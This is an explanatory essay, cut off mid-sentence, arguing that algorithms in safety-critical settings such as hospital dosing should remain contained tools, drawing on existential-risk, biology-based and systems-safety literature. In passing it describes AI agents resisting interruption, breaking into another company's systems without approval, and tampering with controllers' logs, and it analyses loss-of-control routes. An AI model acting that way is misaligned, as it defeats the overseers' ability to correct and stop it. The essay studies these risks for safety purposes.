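# Keeping algorithms as contained tools in safety-critical settings: the case from existential risk

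## What the argument claims

Software helps fly aircraft, run reactors and treat patients, and errors in these settings can kill. Some philosophers, safety engineers and writers on AI policy hold that algorithms used there should remain contained tools under human control. Combined with work on existential risk, this view leads to the stronger claim that deploying algorithms without such limits could end in a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. No single text defends the whole argument, and some of its steps are considerably stronger than others.

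A hypothetical program suggests drug doses in one hospital based on a patient's weight, kidney function and current medicines, and a pharmacist decides whether to order each dose. If the laboratory starts reporting kidney function in a different unit and the program keeps reading the figures as before, some suggestions will be dangerously wrong. But the errors stay within that hospital, and a pharmacist who knows the drug has a fair chance of noticing a dose ten times too high. Now suppose the same program, with its code unchanged, writes orders directly into the records of every hospital in the country. When the laboratories switch units, every hospital gets the same error on the same morning. Nobody checks the dose before it reaches the patient, and a doctor who phones another hospital to compare will hear the same wrong figure.

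In the single hospital, the program is an *algorithmic tool*, meaning that it does a task people have set and its output takes effect only through channels people have provided. *Encapsulation* means limiting a system to one task, one site and a fixed set of inputs, outputs and permissions, so that its failures stay there. The pharmacist provides *human oversight*, meaning that a person can understand, approve, override or stop what the system does. *Unbounded deployment* is the opposite extreme, use with no fixed limit on tasks, connections, number of copies or authority to act. The national version of the program is considerably closer to that extreme. An *AI agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, can come closer still. The word "agent" here implies nothing about inner life.

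A *safety-critical setting* is a use in which failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives aircraft flight control, engine control and nuclear reactor control as examples. Engineers in those fields assume that some components will fail, and they aim to build systems that still do what their designers intended, with minimal harm, when that happens. According to the argument, people should think of the algorithm itself as one of those components.

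### The premises

1. Algorithms fail in situations that their makers did not foresee.
2. In safety-critical settings some of these failures are grave.
3. Wide, connected and autonomous deployment lets failures spread or coincide.
4. At some scale the harm could be existential.
5. Encapsulation and human oversight limit the spread at an acceptable cost.
6. So algorithms in safety-critical settings should remain encapsulated tools.

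Premise 1 rests on the limits of foresight. Testers can try only the situations that occur to them, and a program will encounter others in use. The premise leaves open how often algorithms fail and whether people would fail less. Nobody writes out how a system that learns from data should reach its goal, so, as Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human*, nobody can reliably determine what it will do to get there. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect systems to malfunction occasionally even if researchers solve alignment. They distinguish what they call pure malfunctions from misalignment, which is roughly a system's pursuit of something its makers did not intend.

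Premise 2 almost follows from the definition of a safety-critical setting. Premise 3 covers two mechanisms that need different remedies. In the first, a failure spreads along connections. If those connections are very direct and fast, which is called tight coupling, it spreads before people can step in. In the second, unconnected systems fail at the same time because they share a part, an update or a design fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the dosing error is an example. Disconnecting the hospitals from each other would not have prevented it, but using two independently written programs might have.

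The fifth premise combines an engineering claim with a value judgement that is easy to overlook. Pharmacists also make mistakes, and if automatic ordering killed fewer patients than human ordering does, keeping a person in charge would lead to more deaths. An advocate of encapsulation has to weigh those deaths against the rarer, larger failures that encapsulation prevents. The answer will probably differ between a hospital ward and a nuclear command post.

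In many settings, premises 1, 2 and 5 already support the conclusion. This is the ordinary safety case, and it would hold even if premise 4 were false. Premise 4 changes how much it is acceptable to give up to keep algorithms contained.

### The four dimensions of a bound

Containment involves at least four separate limits, and a system can be tightly restricted in one and loosely in another, so describing it as simply contained or not is too coarse.

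| Dimension | The dosing program, bounded | The dosing program, unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Doses for a fixed list of drugs | Whatever staff ask of it |
| Connections | Reads one hospital's laboratory results | Reads and writes to any system it can reach |
| Number of copies | One site | Every site, from one update |
| Authority to act | Suggests a dose | Orders the dose without approval |

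Three of these have near counterparts in the framework of Stix and colleagues, who ask policymakers to look at a system's deployment context (its intended use and environment), its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). They advise asking whether the task requires each affordance, and granting only the permissions the task needs. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege.

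Copies need separate treatment because a single fault can make them all fail together, a common-cause failure, even when every other limit holds. A dosing program that only gives advice, on one fixed list of drugs, has a narrow task and little authority, but if five thousand hospitals use it, one fault exposes them all. The number of copies alone does not measure the danger, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of possible routes from AI failure to catastrophe, observes that useful work also depends on local information, specialised tools and permissions, and that each site's own safeguards affect what a shared weakness does there.

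Unlike the advisory program, a reactor's automatic shutdown system acts without waiting for anyone, because waiting would defeat its purpose. It still counts as encapsulated because it has one task, one site and few connections, so the argument is not against automation as such. An AI agent that runs as a single copy on a single machine, but has an administrator's password and an open-ended assignment, fails the test because its task and authority are too broad.

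A limit on one system can also be undermined by how people or other systems use its output. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that read-only access to a database rules out direct changes to the data, but the output can still lead to harm if people act on it or a system with wider permissions takes it as input. If a second program turns every suggested dose into an order, the first effectively has authority to order, even if its documentation rules this out. Busy staff who click "accept" each time produce much the same result through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence or judgement should have overruled it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that real oversight requires the reviewer to have usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome.

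Giving a model the authority to act may change how it behaves as well as what it can affect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models used as chatbots. A model's good record in an advisory role is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it can act.

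### When a catastrophe is existential

If the national dosing error killed a hundred thousand people before anyone stopped it, it would be one of the worst technological disasters in history, but still far from an existential catastrophe.

Under the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), a risk is existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A *global catastrophe* is worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* counts a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as recoverable, though both would be horrible, and fatal for many people.

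The difference between the two categories is larger than the difference in the number of deaths. Bostrom cites a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys all the history that could have followed. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater.

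Extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe, however. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the concern is early extinction. Humanity can also lose its future while people survive. One of Bostrom's classes is unrecovered collapse, in which civilisation loses much of its economic and technological capability and never regains it. He adds that anyone who proposes such a scenario must explain why recovery would not occur. Sienicki and Sienicki add permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, possibly in comfort, but permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction.

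The same authors write the relation between the two kinds of disaster as a sum. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about, E an existential outcome, and Q the probability that humanity avoids every permanent loss given that C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers slow routes, such as gradual disempowerment, that involve no acute disaster. For illustration, if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100 and the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards were 99 in 100, the chance of permanent loss through catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000. The formula doesn't explain causes, and the paper assigns it no numbers. But an argument that stops at C leaves out the chance that catastrophe leads to permanent loss, which might be very small.

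An advocate can soften premise 4 in two ways. The first is to read it as a claim about accumulative catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which a superhuman system causes suddenly, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some trigger brings an irreversible collapse. Ordinary algorithms could contribute to the accumulative kind. The second way is to claim only that unbounded deployment is an existential risk factor, a term that *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without itself being one. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that unbounded deployment could end humanity, but it is also less alarming.

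The scale of deployment matters on any reading of the argument. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) held that the AI deployments of its day posed no existential risk because the systems were too limited in capability and scope of application. That judgement predates today's agents, and unbounded deployment removes the limit on scope.

People also disagree about how much a small probability should count. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 human lives could still follow on Earth, assuming it stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a population of at least a billion. If the value of lives simply adds up, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Using that figure in premise 5 would make almost any drawback of encapsulation acceptable, however weak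 the evidence for premise 4. But Bostrom treats the priority of existential safety as a rule of thumb with no absolute validity, and a hospital deciding on dosing software has good reason to do the same.

### Two camps, one conclusion

Writers who disagree about the future of AI can both arrive at the demand for tools.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology that algorithms cannot set their own goals. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the breadth of human intelligence, extremely unlikely to come out of current AI research. He sees the danger in harmful and deceptive applications of narrow algorithms, and argues that people should treat these algorithms as tools and regulate them without delay.

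Aguirre defines AGI as a single system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks AGI is close and that its superhuman form would be uncontrollable. He wants governments to prevent the combination of all three and developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which may be extremely capable but stays under meaningful human control.

Jaeger's camp needs premises 1, 2 and 5, and also premise 3 where the worry is harm at scale. It does not need premise 4, and anyone in the camp who wants to defend that premise has to argue from accumulation or cascades, because they cannot appeal to superintelligence. Aguirre's camp relies heavily on premise 4, and on premise 3 mainly through the word "autonomous". But Aguirre says people can govern the risks of Tool AI, like those of other powerful technologies, and he does not count them as existential. His existential worry would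 therefore not apply to a narrow dosing program, even one used in every hospital in the country. The two camps agree more on the word "tool" than on which systems have to be kept small.

An advocate also can't simply combine Aguirre's and Jaeger's arguments, because evidence that general AI is near supports Aguirre's case and weakens Jaeger's. For the conclusion to hold whichever of them is right, the premises they share, above all premise 5, must hold up independently.

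### What evidence bears on each premise

The case for premise 1 rests on conceptual arguments about what algorithms can and cannot represent, and on records of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) collects failures from deployed systems, including an Air Canada agent that gave out wrong information with high apparent confidence, and interprets them as symptoms of a gap between average benchmark scores and reliable operation. It proposes measuring, among other things, whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy and whether its behaviour stays stable over repeated interactions. Such measurements can provide rates, which a list of failures cannot do without a count of the uses that went well.

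Accident investigations are relevant to premise 2, provided the investigators could separate the software's contribution from that of the operators and the organisation. The evidence for premise 3 comes from models of cascading failure, outages that began in a shared component, and what AI agents did in 2026 once they had access to other systems. Showing that systems are connected does little to prove that a failure would spread between them. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an account of spreading failure must identify the dependencies that would transmit the harm and explain why backups and emergency procedures would not stop it.

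Accident records cannot settle premise 4, because humanity has not suffered an existential catastrophe and nobody could study an extinction afterward, so the case for it has to rest mostly on theory. Bostrom concedes that much of the risk lies in speculative scenarios without precise probabilities. He also warns that when a calculation gives a disaster a tiny probability, the calculation may be more likely to be flawed than the disaster is to happen. The warning applies equally to calculations that yield a large probability. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at each step, so that nobody mistakes proof of serious harm for proof of a route to extinction.

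Premise 5 is the most directly testable. Engineers can examine containment designs, psychologists can measure how often reviewers catch a machine's errors, and the history of markets and regulation gives some idea of whether firms keep limits that cost them money. Recent incidents also provide evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists sandboxing, or running a system inside a closed environment, among the requirements for further progress on agent safety. This is expert support for containment as a research priority, but weaker evidence that existing containment works. Favourable results may also go out of date. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* cautioned that safety techniques that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

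## Arguments from what algorithms are

Premise 1, that algorithms fail in situations their makers did not foresee, may be true only of today's software, in which case better engineering will gradually remove these failures. Some philosophers think instead that the premise follows from what an algorithm is. Jaeger argues for this by comparing algorithms with living things. His target is the prospect of AGI, so his reasoning has to be adapted for use in an argument about safety.

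### Goals, bodies and worlds

A living cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, and the proteins fold into working shapes only because the cell keeps its internal chemistry within narrow limits. It does this by moving nutrients and waste through a membrane that the metabolism also produces. If any of these processes stops for long, the others stop too. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. According to Jaeger, a system that has to work to keep existing has a goal that nobody gave it, and other things become good or bad for it in relation to that goal. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is an agent in this minimal sense, which requires no thought or awareness.

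An algorithm does not have to do anything to persist. Someone can store it, erase it and reload it years later, and it will run as before. Its goals come from outside, although training can make this hard to see. A large language model, for example, learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage because its developers chose that task. Jaeger grants that software can have some autonomy, such as selecting among tasks without a person directly involved. But it always does so on behalf of a person or an organisation.

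His second contrast is that cells do not separate software from hardware, whereas engineers separate them as cleanly as they can so that one machine can run many programs. A cell's genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding, a physical process that the genes do not encode. The cell's "program" therefore helps build the machine that runs it. An algorithm can affect the physical world only by influencing its user or through hardware that people have attached to it. On Jaeger's account, this also holds for robots, because people still supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the software.

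The third contrast, between small and large worlds, matters most for safety. Jaeger takes the terms from the statistician L. J. Savage. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026), he used chess as his example of a small world. Chess allows an astronomical number of moves, but the legal ones in any position are completely clear. In a large world, which need not be bigger, information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading, and someone has to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it. For example, when a patient arrives on a hospital ward tired and confused, the cause might be a drug, an infection or a recent bereavement, and whoever sees the patient has to decide which facts matter.

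Jaeger argues that no algorithm can make that decision from scratch. An algorithm needs a search space, a set of possibilities to work through. To define it, someone must already know which aspects of the situation are relevant. If finding those aspects is itself a search, it needs its own search space, and so on without end. The frame problem in AI is a narrower version of this difficulty. Organisms avoid the regress because evolution has already made some things matter to them.

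He concludes that algorithms are tools, and proposes the name "algorithmic mimicry" for what the field calls artificial intelligence. He accepts that these tools outperform people at many well-defined tasks, including chess, complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs. He worries about delegation, and his paper ends by asking why people would voluntarily hand their agency to a machine that has none. In the interview with Brain Inspired, he predicted that companies replacing staff with AI will find that it cannot exercise judgement or bear responsibility, and will then keep a person nearby as a "responsibility sink", only to take the blame. That arrangement can look just like human oversight on paper.

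None of this supports premise 4, since Jaeger calls artificial superintelligence an unrealistic myth and does not argue that algorithms could cause human extinction.

### Lists that nobody can finish

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that algorithms will never reach true general intelligence. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term *affordance* for an opportunity or obstacle that an agent meets on the way to its goals. A plastic bank card, for example, is made for payments, but it can also scrape ice off a windscreen, open some latches and steady a wobbly table. What an object affords depends on the agent's motives, abilities and surroundings, so they argue that no list of uses made in advance can be complete. They define an algorithm as something that turns specified inputs into specified outputs, and infer that it cannot discover and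 exploit new affordances, which organisms do all the time.

One of their examples is a puzzle that looks like algebra, but treating it as algebra gives a very complicated answer. The simple solution is to count the closed loops in the shapes of the digits. A program that received only the numerical values could never find this solution, however fast it ran, because its inputs leave out the shapes, though a program that received an image of the page might. The example clearly shows that a fixed description of a problem can exclude its solution, but it is weaker evidence that every algorithm must work from too narrow a description.

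Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reach a similar verdict from mathematics. Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Smith a philosopher. In simplified form, they reason as follows:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
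4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and insist that faster computers will not help. In their second edition (2025), they keep the core argument and apply it to large language models such as ChatGPT.

The first step looks weakest. Engineers built aircraft without emulating birds, and language models produce fluent text without containing a model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to AGI, and they deny that machines will ever master human language. But a reader who doubts the first step can accept everything they say about complex systems and still expect very capable machines.

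Their account of narrow successes is more useful for safety, and it doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible. DeepMind built a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Landgrebe and Smith attribute this to a confined setting that rules determine completely, and to engineers who supplied carefully packaged examples of play. Conversation has no such rules, and they argue that nobody can collect a representative sample of it for training. A hospital could likewise ask whether the patients in a dosing program's training data represent the patients it will be used for.

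### Keeping the algorithm where its world fits

If an algorithm works only inside a world that people have defined for it, people should use it only where the real setting matches that definition. The dosing program's world includes a number called "kidney function" in a particular unit. When the laboratory changes the unit but not the number's name or format, the program keeps calculating as if the unit were the same. A pharmacist can catch the mistake because she knows what the drug is for and can ask about things the program has no variable for, such as whether the laboratory has bought a new machine.

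Designers can sometimes choose a setting that already obeys fixed rules, or change one until it does. Railways did this long before computers, by putting trains on rails and fencing off the track. A health service could require every laboratory to use the same unit. Encapsulation also helps, because a fixed set of inputs and permissions keeps out much of what the definition omits. Designers can also make the program reject any kidney figure outside a plausible range. But every such check covers a case that someone thought of, and if Roli and colleagues are right, the list of cases will never be complete. Human oversight is therefore useful for more than checking the output a second time, because the reviewer may notice that the problem itself has changed.

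The argument does not establish how often that will happen. Jaeger told Brain Inspired that his claim is about the design of these machines and is not empirical. Such a claim is compatible with a program failing every day or once a century. The definition behind a reactor's automatic shutdown system may match reality so well that a case outside it never comes up. People also have limits, and Jaeger himself says that every organism has a partial and biased view of its world. Someone who can take on an ill-defined problem may still fail to solve it, especially at night on an understaffed ward.

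A more serious difficulty is that learned systems handle many cases nobody listed. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that DeepMind's program, by playing against itself, produced strategies absent from the examples its engineers supplied. Jaeger replies that whatever a model finds was already in the data, even if no human could have seen it there. That may correctly explain where the ability comes from, but Jaeger still concedes that the ability exists. So the impossibility of a complete list doesn't imply that an algorithm will fail on every unlisted case. It still supports the weaker claim that some unlisted cases will go wrong and nobody can say beforehand which, and this is enough for Premise 1.

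General-purpose models also make the practical advice harder to follow. Anyone can compare the dosing program's short list of variables with what happens on a ward. A language model accepts any text, so its definition covers every situation that can be described in words. Jaeger still counts this as a small world, because in his sense a small world can be astronomically vast, but the model can fail badly within it. A developer who wants to contain such a model therefore has to rely on the range of situations in which it has been tested. That boundary is blurrier, and it comes from experience rather than from the concept of an algorithm.

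### Does it matter whether the agency is real?

Imitated agency can do the same damage as real agency. A program can order a fatal dose without wishing to kill anyone. If a program moves money or deletes records in pursuit of a goal that its operator typed in, the people affected lose as much as they would if the goal were the program's own. A program also doesn't need a survival instinct to resist interruption, because staying switched on is useful for almost any task.

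The biological argument allows for such programs. Roli and colleagues say that powerful AI systems with impressive and general abilities may still be possible, and deny only that these would amount to AGI. They hold that an organism's behaviour originates partly in its own internal organisation, whereas AI agents convert inputs into actions. A sceptic can object that a trained model also has an internal organisation with a history, in the billions of numerical weights that training has adjusted and in the record of the conversation so far. Defenders can reply that having a memory is different from maintaining oneself, which is fair given their definition. For safety, though, the similarity matters more, because if a system's behaviour depends on a long internal history, its present input is a poor guide to what it will do next, whether or not it is alive.

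Jaeger's defence of the distinction is practical. He said on Brain Inspired that people are quick to see agents everywhere, and that conversational software exploits this weakness. He would like designers to copy *Star Trek*, where the crew address the ship's computer as "Computer" and use it for information but make the judgements themselves. In his paper, he endorses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of machines that pass for people to counterfeit money. These suggestions are sensible, because someone who mistakes a program for a colleague will probably give it too much authority, but they do not show that a machine without real agency does less harm once it has that authority. The philosopher Shannon Vallor comes closer to describing the danger in a remark that Landgrebe and Smith quote with approval. She worries less about robot overlords than about software systems that "aren't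 smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc" on human institutions.

In one place, Jaeger does draw a conclusion about safety from what algorithms are. He writes that they will keep relying on people to mediate their effect on the world for the foreseeable future, and he treats this as a reason not to expect an autonomous AGI to run free. "Mediate" could mean that people build the connections through which software acts, or that a person stands between each output and its effect. The first is as true of the newest AI agents as of a pocket calculator, but it does not imply the second. An agent with network access can send messages, run programs and change files on distant machines without anyone approving each step. In 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone's approval.

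Jaeger's claim is therefore true in the first sense but out of date in the second, which is the one containment depends on. The word "channels" in the definition of an algorithmic tool is ambiguous in the same way. An open network connection is one channel, but it leads to thousands of others that its provider may never have considered. An agent can exploit a flaw in one of them without having goals of its own in the biological sense.

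In the interview with Brain Inspired, Jaeger also dismissed the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Jaeger says that it would soon run out of materials and that people could pull the plug at any time. The limit on materials offers little reassurance, because the machine would stop only after using them up. Pulling the plug works only if someone notices in time, has access to the plug and can pull it without doing serious harm. Switching off the national dosing program, for example, would leave every hospital without its ordering system on the same day. Jaeger added that models have lately been plateauing, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark results of 2026, but his argument from design does not depend on that claim.

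### Agency without intelligence

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, starts from nearly the same biology but reaches a more alarming conclusion. He too thinks that intelligence by itself motivates nothing and that only living things have free agency. But evolution produced agency in bacteria long before it produced intelligence, so he asks whether machines could also acquire agency first. He considers this a nearer threat than superintelligence. These machines would draw energy from their surroundings and make their own replacements. He notes that bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do, and argues that such machines could spread like smallpox or zebra mussels and do widespread harm with very little intelligence.

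His evidence only weakly supports his warning. He describes a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He also cites a digital model of how bees solve numerical tasks without any concept of number. Both show that simple systems can be surprisingly capable in the right environment, but neither could copy itself. Hossaini says engineers around the world are developing self-fuelling machines, while Jaeger told Brain Inspired that nobody is actively pursuing hardware that manufactures itself. The two statements are compatible, because a machine that finds its own fuel is still far from one that builds its own successor. Jaeger does not think living machines are impossible in principle. He says a sentient one would count as a living system with its own agenda, like a cat, and he wonders why anyone would want to build it.

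Hossaini's scenario cannot supply the support that premise 4 lacks, because it depends on machines nobody has built and stops short of permanent loss. He suggests that a population of reproducing machines "may challenge humanity long before it talks", which would at least give writers who reject superintelligence a way for machines to escape human control. But invasive species and epidemics have done enormous damage without ending humanity, and he does not explain why machines of this kind would be worse.

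His remedies are more useful, because they are measurable. He wants engineering standards that restrict a machine's capacity to take energy directly from its environment, energy audits to look for emergent agency on the internet, and containment methods adapted from epidemiology. The energy measures suit the machines he fears, but they would miss an AI agent in a data centre, which runs on electricity its operator pays for and doesn't have to find its own. Epidemiological containment applies better to software. Epidemiologists can trace an outbreak through contacts and case numbers without asking whether the pathogen has goals. The equivalents for software are connections and copies, and people can limit both without deciding whether an algorithm is an agent.

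## How a local failure could become a catastrophe

Counting a program's connections and copies shows how far a failure could spread, but not why it would get past the people and devices meant to stop it. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an explanation after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He came to think that some accidents result from a system's structure, and that better parts or more careful operators would not prevent them.

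### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's theory combines two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's note on Perrow's book, describes a tightly coupled system as one in which a process, once begun, must finish within a certain period. The note counts many health care organisations as complex, but only hospitals as tightly coupled.

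*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and tight coupling makes them cascade. These accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are unavoidable in such systems, even if they are rare.

The national dosing program could have an accident like this. Suppose a separate program watches the pharmacy's stock and switches to a substitute drug when supplies run low. The laboratories change their unit, the dosing program orders ten times too much, the stock runs down and the second program makes the switch. Staff see a shortage and an unfamiliar medicine, so they look for a supply problem. Somebody would probably work out what had happened within a week, but if orders are filled in ten minutes, patients receive the wrong doses before then.

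Perrow recommends building systems from modules, so that a failure in one does not bring down the rest and engineers can test each separately. This is similar to encapsulation, but encapsulation also limits a system's task and authority. He thinks people should abandon any system that could cause a catastrophe and cannot be divided into modules, including existing nuclear plants.

Perrow is more sceptical of extra safeguards. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that warnings and safety devices add complexity and may create new kinds of accident, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) reports that he makes the same objection to backup components. A second program that checks every dose would catch some errors, but it could also misread a unit, delay an urgent order or lead the pharmacist to assume that someone else has already checked.

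Modules may also have a drawback. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising a system reduces coupling but increases complexity, and centralising it does the reverse. Perrow thinks modules reduce both. Whether modules add complexity probably depends on how much they interact. A hundred hospital programs that never communicate are easy to understand, but a hundred that constantly adjust to one another's orders may be harder to follow than one national program.

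The evidence for Perrow's theory of normal accidents is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But he says that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because both resulted from management failures that complexity and coupling only made worse. Chernobyl therefore fit his forecast but doesn't confirm the mechanism he proposed. The theory also doesn't specify how often normal accidents should happen, so a decade without one would not refute it.

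Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI in high-risk work must together form a high-reliability organisation, meaning one that runs hazardous technology with very few accidents. He also warns that more powerful technology magnifies mistakes. He and Perrow could both be right, because a careful organisation can make failures rarer while the structure of the system still determines how far the remaining ones spread.

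*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by the political scientist Matthijs Maas that even narrow AI is prone to what Perrow called normal accidents, because it is opaque and fast, and because its developers are racing one another and safety is only one of their aims. The paper therefore suggests remedies that include keeping AI out of some important social functions and limiting its autonomy and speed, which are forms of encapsulation. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires describing the actual interactions.

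### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that an accident can happen even when no part has failed. In the dosing example, the laboratory reports kidney function correctly in its new unit, the program does its arithmetic correctly, and the ordering system delivers what the program orders. But nobody was responsible for making sure the laboratory and the program used the same unit. Engineers who tested each part separately would find nothing wrong.

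Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. A system is safe as long as it stays within certain limits, called safety constraints, and an accident means that its controllers failed to keep it there. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents. They usually form a hierarchy. In a hospital, for example, a pharmacist controls orders, managers control how the pharmacist works and a regulator controls the hospital.

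Her method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, set out for AI:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that can lead to them.
2. Map who controls what, through which actions and with what feedback.
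3. Ask how each action could be unsafe: missing when needed, taken when not needed, badly timed, or kept up for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could bring each of these unsafe actions about.

For the dosing program, the loss is a patient's death, the hazard is an order above the safe dose, and one control action is switching the program off. That action can go wrong in four ways that buying a more accurate program would not fix. A manager who never hears that the unit has changed will not switch the program off, and one who hears an hour later will switch it off too late. A manager could also restart it before anyone has corrected the unit, or someone could switch it off unnecessarily because of a false alarm.

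Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses agents to write its own code. They were looking for ways the company could reach *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. They based the company on documents published by real developers and regulators. Its monitoring took 30 minutes to respond, long enough for a fast agent to do a great deal. Reviewers checked each code change separately, so nobody checked their combined effect. The published documents named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who could reduce it.

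These findings are based on the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have the missing controls. They also expect that other analysts would find somewhat different hazards. Even so, the gap matters for encapsulation, because if people have the authority to loosen a limit but not to tighten it, the limit will tend to loosen.

Leveson's approach has limits when applied to AI. Barrett and colleagues leave out interactions among several agents and between separate systems, which is where a large cascade would happen. They also don't know whether the method works for AGI, though they suggest that mapping the controls might at least show designers that a system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that takes its title from Leveson's book and follows a 2026 conference talk, adds that a capable agent, unlike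 a faulty valve, can act on its own controllers, for example by tampering with the logs they rely on.

### A cascade in numbers

Carlucci and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet calculate the risk of loss of control. There is no accepted way to divide the route to it into steps, no past catastrophe to estimate a rate from, and no mature test of a model's tendency to misbehave. The numbers below are therefore invented. They illustrate how the size of a cascade depends on connections, but cannot be used to estimate how likely a cascade is.

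Suppose each failed system is linked to k others and brings down each of them with probability q. On average it then causes R = kq further failures. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. With k = 20 and q = 0.04, R is 0.8. The first failure causes 0.8 others on average, those cause 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The average total, counting the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 5.

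The sum is finite only if R is below 1. Keeping q at 0.04 and changing the number of links gives:

| Links per system (k) | R | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 40 | 1.6 | No finite average |

Going from 10 links to 14 would raise the average from 1.7 to 2.3, but going from 20 to 24 would multiply it by five. An organisation that adds links one at a time might see little change for years before the average rises sharply.

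Cascades also vary widely in size. With R = 0.8, about 45% end with the first failure, while a few grow far larger than the average of five failures. This assumes that the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of many independent and individually unlikely events.

Above the threshold, let s be the probability that a cascade dies out. A cascade dies out only if every cascade it sets off also dies out, so under the Poisson assumption s = e^(R(s − 1)). For R = 1.6, the relevant solution is about 0.36. So about 64% of cascades never die out in this idealised model, where there are always more systems to bring down. In a real network, they would continue until they ran short of new systems. The other 36% stop by themselves, so a small outage that soon ended is little evidence that the network is safe.

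Encapsulation can reduce k by removing connections, and q by checking what passes along those that remain. There is some evidence that q can be high among AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures that spread because one agent accepts another's mistaken output as valid. It cites a study by Barrak in which one agent planned the work, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. But those agents shared one task, so the study is only weak evidence about whether a hospital's failure would bring down a power company.

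### Safeguards that fail together

Now suppose that three safeguards stand between the dosing program and a patient: a limit on the size of orders, a second program that recalculates the dose, and a pharmacist. Each misses 1% of dangerous orders. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same order with probability

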